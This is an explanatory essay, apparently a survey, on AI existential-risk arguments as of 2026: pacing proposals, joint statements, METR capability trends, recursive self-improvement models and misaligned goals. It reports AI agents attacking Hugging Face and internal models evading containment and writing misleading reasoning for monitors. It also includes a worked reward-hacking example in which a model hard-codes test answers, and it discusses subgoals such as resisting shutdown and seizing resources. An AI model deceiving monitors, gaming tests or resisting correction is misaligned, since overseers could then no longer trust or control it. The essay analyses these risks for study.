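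Christiano's immediate demand is that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If a rival state has already stolen a company's models or the methods for building them, the company will be reluctant to slow down when its systems start to misbehave, because slowing down would give that state the lead. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

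This argument could persuade people who worry about China but don't expect an AI takeover. It is less likely to persuade those who expect other companies to use those months to catch up. Christiano admits that few people share his view. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

### Amodei, and the rivals who agreed with him

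For years Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the idea of slowing down AI development. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought using the time for alignment research would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the situation had changed and that companies should now pace their work. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

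One of Amodei's two reasons is speed. Since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because AI systems are doing more of the work to build their successors. When each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, the cycle is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. Such a swarm might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if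 AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

Each reason depends on the other, because fast progress would be mostly good news if the systems behaved well, and bad behavior would be less alarming if developers had ten years to correct it. The forecast also assumes that the faults will stay the same while the abilities grow, which is doubtful. Developers will try to train out what went wrong in July, and people who defend computer networks will have better AI too. But a more capable system may also be better at hiding its faults. Although the forecast has a date, between March and September 2027, it is as hard to test as Hinton's deadlines. Amodei said only that a swarm could be capable of this, so tests of what agents can do would be better evidence.

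Amodei believes that having an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company and ends with agreements between states.

Two of his main competitors agreed within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Donald Trump disagreed when asked the next day whether the industry should slow down. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges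 AI slowdown*.

### Five joint statements

The joint statements show which demands people with such different views could agree on. The earliest was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety rules during the pause. Their fears included propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". The Decoder reported that Musk, Bengio, Russell and Gary Marcus signed. No leading company paused, and Musk founded a competing company, xAI, that same year.

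Two months later, people who had not supported a pause signed a far shorter statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that these people took extinction seriously, but it contained no specific proposals, so it does not show what they would give up to prevent it.

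The paper by Bengio and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024, is the most detailed of the five. Its 25 authors estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They wanted developers to have to show that a frontier model was safe, and governments to be ready to license or halt the most dangerous work. They also proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This makes the proposal easier for sceptics to accept, because the strictest rules will never apply if they are right that progress will stall.

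On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), a much more varied group demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Whether it differs from a ban in practice depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions. If a scientific consensus requires Yudkowsky's agreement, the prohibition could last for decades.

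The organisers also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, concluded from this that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because some of the 95% may dislike the status quo for other reasons or have no opinion, and the 64% figure is better evidence for his case.

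The most recent of the five statements came from employees of frontier AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gained 1,134 of their signatures on its first day in July 2026, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Stan (2026) emphasises in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

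| Date | Statement | Prominent signers | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Marcus | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority |
| May 2024 | Paper in *Science* | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman | A third of AI research budgets for safety; developers to prove that frontier models are safe |
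| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Bannon, Rice | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI | US support for developing ways to slow automated AI research |

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed statements that would have stopped some of the companies' work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, but did not sign the pause letter. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request to the government, but did not commit his own company to anything until his essay two months later.

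### Whether company heads profit from the alarm

Given this record, some critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. After Amodei's essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Open-source AI here means models that anyone can download and run. A critic in The Wire asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that companies find it cheaper to warn about a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already cause.

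Company heads could benefit from making this argument. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may impress investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Strict rules also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

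When someone has a motive to make a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it, though the claim may still be true. Warnings are therefore more informative when they come from people who lose something by giving them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, but campaigning against both companies seems unlikely to increase their value. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also said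 that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that racing would eventually force it to do so.

Coxon's account also counts against the theory that executives exaggerate the danger for commercial reasons, since they would then sound more worried in public than in private. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear privately. Another researcher, Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then confirmed publicly that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Newport was appalled. His title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill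 Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, points to a different accusation, that people who sincerely believe this shouldn't be building the technology. This accusation of recklessness assumes that the companies believe their own warnings, so it and the accusation of insincerity weaken each other.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November, Mills (2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees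 considered executives out of touch with the severity of the risks, which seems inconsistent with Marks's remark unless he meant senior researchers, not management. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company.

Anonymous sources can have grievances, and contented employees rarely call a journalist or resign, so anonymous accounts and resignations are both biased samples of what employees think. Even so, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow the industry that pays them, and many presumably own shares in it.

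Some signers of the extinction statement had no AI to sell, including the cryptographer Martin Hellman and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Academics gain attention and research money from a frightening subject, but most of them would gain nothing from rules that shut out Anthropic's rivals. Meta's leaders did not sign, although they ran a large AI company that could have afforded regulation. This looks like evidence against the theory of self-interest, but it also fits Palihapitiya's version of that theory, because Meta was sharing its models with outsiders and restrictions on open models would have hurt the company.

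Palihapitiya's objection is therefore a weak reply to the warning but a stronger one to some of the proposed remedies. Mills reports that some people think one solution is for the leading companies to keep the most capable models to themselves and sell only limited access. That would concentrate power much as Palihapitiya fears, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

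The other common objection is that warnings about superintelligence draw limited public attention away from problems such as biased algorithms and misinformation. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite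 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated one or more of the following: how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome is, and how great its impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The result most favourable to the critics came in May, when the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted *P* = 0.051), and the larger June experiment found no significant change. In June, participants in every group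 thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, that frightening headlines make readers care less about discrimination or lost jobs. But people can rate one worry higher without rating another lower, while money a government spends on one problem can't be spent on another. Participants also read only five headlines in one sitting, far fewer than people see over years of news coverage. Critics who fear that legislators and research funders will neglect present harms would need evidence about laws and grants, which the researchers did not collect.

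Bengio and colleagues reply that society can address present and future risks together, because they often have similar causes and solutions. This is true of some of their proposals. Outside audits, incident reports and legal liability would help someone rejected for a job because of a biased program, and help regulators notice a dangerous model. It is less true of a ban on superintelligence, which wouldn't help that applicant.

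Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They find that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon resigned. His post about AI killing everyone had more than 115 million views by the following day, and Berkowitz describes a surge of anger that week among the public and in Congress. But a week of anger doesn't show that the pressure will last, and Coxon's readers may have been responding to his resignation as much as to his prediction.

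## Whether AI capabilities will keep accelerating

The Capability premise claims both that AI as able as people may come soon and that progress may accelerate. Acceleration means that each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If the best models became twice as capable every year for a decade, they might overtake people without any acceleration. Much of the evidence on both claims comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

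### How long a task AI can complete

METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

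p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would have an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. It also averages over very uneven abilities. For example, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

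In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. They also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is faster than from 2019 through 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

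A working month is about 167 hours, about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, public models would reach it in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. At the older rate of roughly seven months per doubling, they would take about 18 months.

The date depends more on whether the trend continues than on exactly where it stands now. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by a little over four months.

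However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this difference can't explain the growth since then, but it does make the longer-term trend a less reliable guide to future growth.

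Forecasts by Cotra, who works at METR, show how hard these numbers are to interpret. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she decided this was much too low, because METR had just estimated about 12 hours for a new Claude model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours was close to her original prediction, although the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

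### What a month-long horizon would not show

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who attempt them know no more about the project than a new freelancer would. A model with a month-long horizon could therefore complete about half of the tasks that would take a capable newcomer a month to do from written instructions. An experienced employee also has to draw on half-remembered conversations, adapt to changing requirements and deal with colleagues who disagree. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

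Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

If the same ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of visual computer use. However, METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains. If visual computer use improved as fast as software, it would be only 19 to 24 months behind, so anyone who relies on such gaps for safety needs a reason to think they will last.

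### Growth in computing power

AI improves partly because developers use more chips and partly because they find better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Developers have also concentrated chips in larger sites, which helps them train more capable models. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

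Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year, which makes algorithms three times as efficient. Historically, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying that growth by the threefold efficiency gain gives 12- to 15-fold annual growth in "effective compute". If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year.

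This growth in hardware may not last. It needs electricity, capital and land, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. People who still expect progress to speed up usually think it will come from better algorithms, because a company can improve those without building more data centres.

### AI that improves AI

I. J. Good predicted that recursive self-improvement, the cycle that worries Amodei, would accelerate. Once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, he wrote in 1965, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that this is not certain. Even if machines took over all the research, progress could slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

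AI companies now report that part of the cycle has begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, according to Cunningham and colleagues, engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its Claude Mythos Preview model with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project, and the model did better 64% of the time.

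Most of these figures measure activity, and a company can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. On those figures, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

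The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

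In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Proposals to limit self-improvement depend on thresholds of this kind.

### When the cycle speeds up and when it fades

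Whether the cycle sustains itself depends on how much progress research produces. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers AI systems that do all the research while the number of chips stays the same. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research.

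Suppose r is 2. To double efficiency again, the AI researchers need to increase their total effort by only a factor of √2, or about 1.41. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.41/2, or 71%, of the time. If r is 0.5, they must quadruple their total effort. Working twice as fast, they take twice as long. In general each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Starting from a doubling that takes a year, the times in months are:

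| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but software might improve a great deal first. In the bottom row, the fourth doubling alone takes eight years.

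Eth and Davidson concluded from past research on algorithms that r could be high enough for a runaway cycle. Cunningham and colleagues estimated r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year. A runaway cycle requires r to be above 1, and neither growth rate is known precisely enough to tell whether it is.

People still do much of the research, however, so the present cycle is weaker than the table assumes. Better models speed up research only as far as researchers can use them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the cycle would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual effect from Anthropic's experience. Its released models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, and its engineers judged that AI made them four times as productive.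 Four is about 1.09 to the 16th power, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The cycle was therefore not sustaining itself over that period, even by the engineers' estimate, which was probably too high. But 9% is an average, and the effect per point has been growing.

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic two months later doesn't show that the cycle has become self-sustaining. For that, the cycle must speed up with staff and chips held fixed, and AI companies have been adding both. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suddenly putting so many agents to work may give a company a large but one-time increase in pace.

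Some kinds of improvement also have low limits. If a piece of software uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, so progress may come in spurts that end when the parts AI helps less with slow down the whole process.

### Whether experiments will hold research back

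AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. A million automated researchers might make little more progress than a thousand if they had no chips to run their experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so researchers with few chips can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are strong complements, so adding one without the other achieves little. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and computing power and couldn't say which model was right.

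Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply is weaker if the best new algorithms help only in larger training runs, because a company would then need more chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

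The results of 2026 count against the most extreme version of this objection, that chips already limit research so tightly that extra labour makes almost no difference. Davidson (2026), Eth's co-author, points out in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled even though computing power had not grown any faster. He still thinks the chip shortage could become serious later, and calls a runaway cycle "far from inevitable". METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted its analysis of particular bottlenecks.

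### Whether a few human tasks are enough to slow it

Research could also stall on whatever AI still can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the fastest possible pace when AI can do a fraction α of research tasks, computing power is unlimited, and people must do the rest:

maximum pace = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the pace people would achieve alone, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how easily one research task can substitute for another. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0) and AI does 90% of them, the limit is ten times the human pace, because people who used to divide their time among ten tasks can now spend all of it on one. If σ is 0.5 instead, the limit is a hundred times the human pace.

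A few tasks that are hard to automate would rule out unlimited acceleration, but research could still go ten times as fast, which is enough to worry about. Davidson is unsure whether a runaway cycle would happen, but still expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and adds that "we can't handle that".

Tasks that require judgement are the most likely to need people. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody can quickly score a decision about which line of research to pursue. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. OpenAI says that people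 still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The result for Mythos Preview is a reason to doubt this objection, since choosing the next step in a project also takes judgement. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project. The objection has held up better in 2026 than the one about chips.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require growth to accelerate for a long time. He considers this an extraordinary claim and says its defenders have not supplied the evidence it needs. One reason for his doubt is that researchers in most fields find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. For example, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more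 than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The chip example is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks. Over four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is about four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about twenty doublings in all. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but r was still well above the level at which growth would speed up if chips could do the research themselves. The feedback model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the dispute is about how quickly this happens.

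Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Chip density is a different measure from intelligence, and returns that hold for four decades of human research might collapse after a few years of much faster research by machines. Cunningham and colleagues note that agents working alone on optimisation problems often hit diminishing returns quickly. Davidson thinks recent progress shows that returns to research are slightly higher than he had expected, partly because reinforcement learning made new, easy improvements available. These could also run out, so the results of 2026 weaken Thorstad's objection only a little.

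### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

OpenAI has published measurements of how well agents do its own researchers' work, and the results are much less impressive than benchmark scores. In its November report, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Two months earlier, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents had needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

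A success rate just under half on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of about that length. METR's 27-hour horizon is 7 to 14 times longer. If both horizons grew at METR's rate, the horizon on real research would lag the benchmark's by 10 to 14 months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much bigger and is growing. He compares benchmark and in-house figures for the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also writes that from June to October, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation.

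The 80% figure is fragile, though. Some of the work researchers hand to an agent is vague or impossible. If that were true of a fifth of the tasks at every length, even a perfect agent could never do better than 80%. Naam's 26.7 hours is also estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly, and he has little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. The comparison at 50% is more reliable, and it still shows a large gap.

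The same problem affects the evidence for acceleration. Anthropic's doubled pace is mainly a faster rise in benchmark scores. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models might therefore improve quickly at checkable work and more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this needn't stop the cycle, because improving an algorithm is largely checkable work. The cycle could produce systems that are superhuman at designing efficient software but mediocre at running a business or a laboratory, at least until some discovery in software design helped them with other work.

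This objection has gained more support in 2026 than any other, because companies have finally published figures for real work. But a lag of a year or two, or slow adoption by businesses, would change only the date at which AI could match people, not the rest of the premise. The premise would be wrong altogether only if the gap kept widening for years, and Naam's evidence for that covers four months at one company.

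## Whether capable AI would pursue goals nobody intended

An agent that can work alone for a month will do good or harm depending on what it is trying to achieve. According to the Goals premise, developers using present methods can't guarantee that an agent is trying to achieve what people want, though some agents may be. Critics mostly dispute a stronger claim that people often add to this premise, that capable AI would seek power.

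### How training can reward the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score leaves something out, the model can learn to score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In an example Thorstad gives, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to turn the brick on its end instead.

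Suppose developers train a model to write programs that find the shortest route between two towns. An automatic test tries each program on three pairs of towns and scores it 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise. The problem is hard, so only 10% of honest attempts pass. In 1% of its attempts, the model reads the test file and writes a program that contains only the three expected answers, which always passes.

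Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by a factor proportional to its average score. Cheating scores ten times as well as honest work, so the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows tenfold each round. Over three rounds, cheating rises from 1% of attempts to 9%, then 50%, then 91%, and the average score rises from 11% to 92%. Developers who look only at the score will think the model has become excellent at finding routes, although it now rarely tries to find one. Real training changes the weights in smaller steps, but in the same direction, until somebody notices the problem and fixes the test.

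The model in this example may have learned only a habit, such as copying the expected answers when a problem is hard, rather than a goal. But developers train models on many kinds of problems with many kinds of tests, and no single trick works on all of them. A more general strategy is to find out how the grader works and then satisfy it. A model that had learned this strategy would be seeking the score itself, even on tasks it had never seen.

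A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Researchers disagree about whether systems trained on rewards come to seek reward. Turner (2024) argues in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that they needn't, because a reward only determines how strongly training reinforces what the model just did. Critics replied in the comments that developers design these algorithms to maximise reward, and that a capable enough model would do better if it learned to work out what earns reward. Turner's doubts concerned language models with only light training of this kind. When someone asked about very long training on varied tasks, with rewards for results, he agreed that it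 could be "a very bad idea" and added, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Developers have since moved much closer to that kind of training.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in 2008. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the subgoals Omohundro expected AI systems to share include surviving, keeping their present goals, improving themselves and acquiring resources.

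A system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would result in fewer digits. It would also have a reason to improve its algorithms and acquire more computers. A system with the goal of curing a disease or proving theorems would have the same four reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that existential catastrophe is therefore the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, which would have a use for the resources people depend on and might treat people as a threat.

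Thorstad replies that this argument combines three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply the second, and still less the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if these restraints are missing or too weak.

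### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner had earlier led an attempt to settle part of this dispute with mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that moves among a finite number of situations, called states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always chooses the moves that bring it the most reward.

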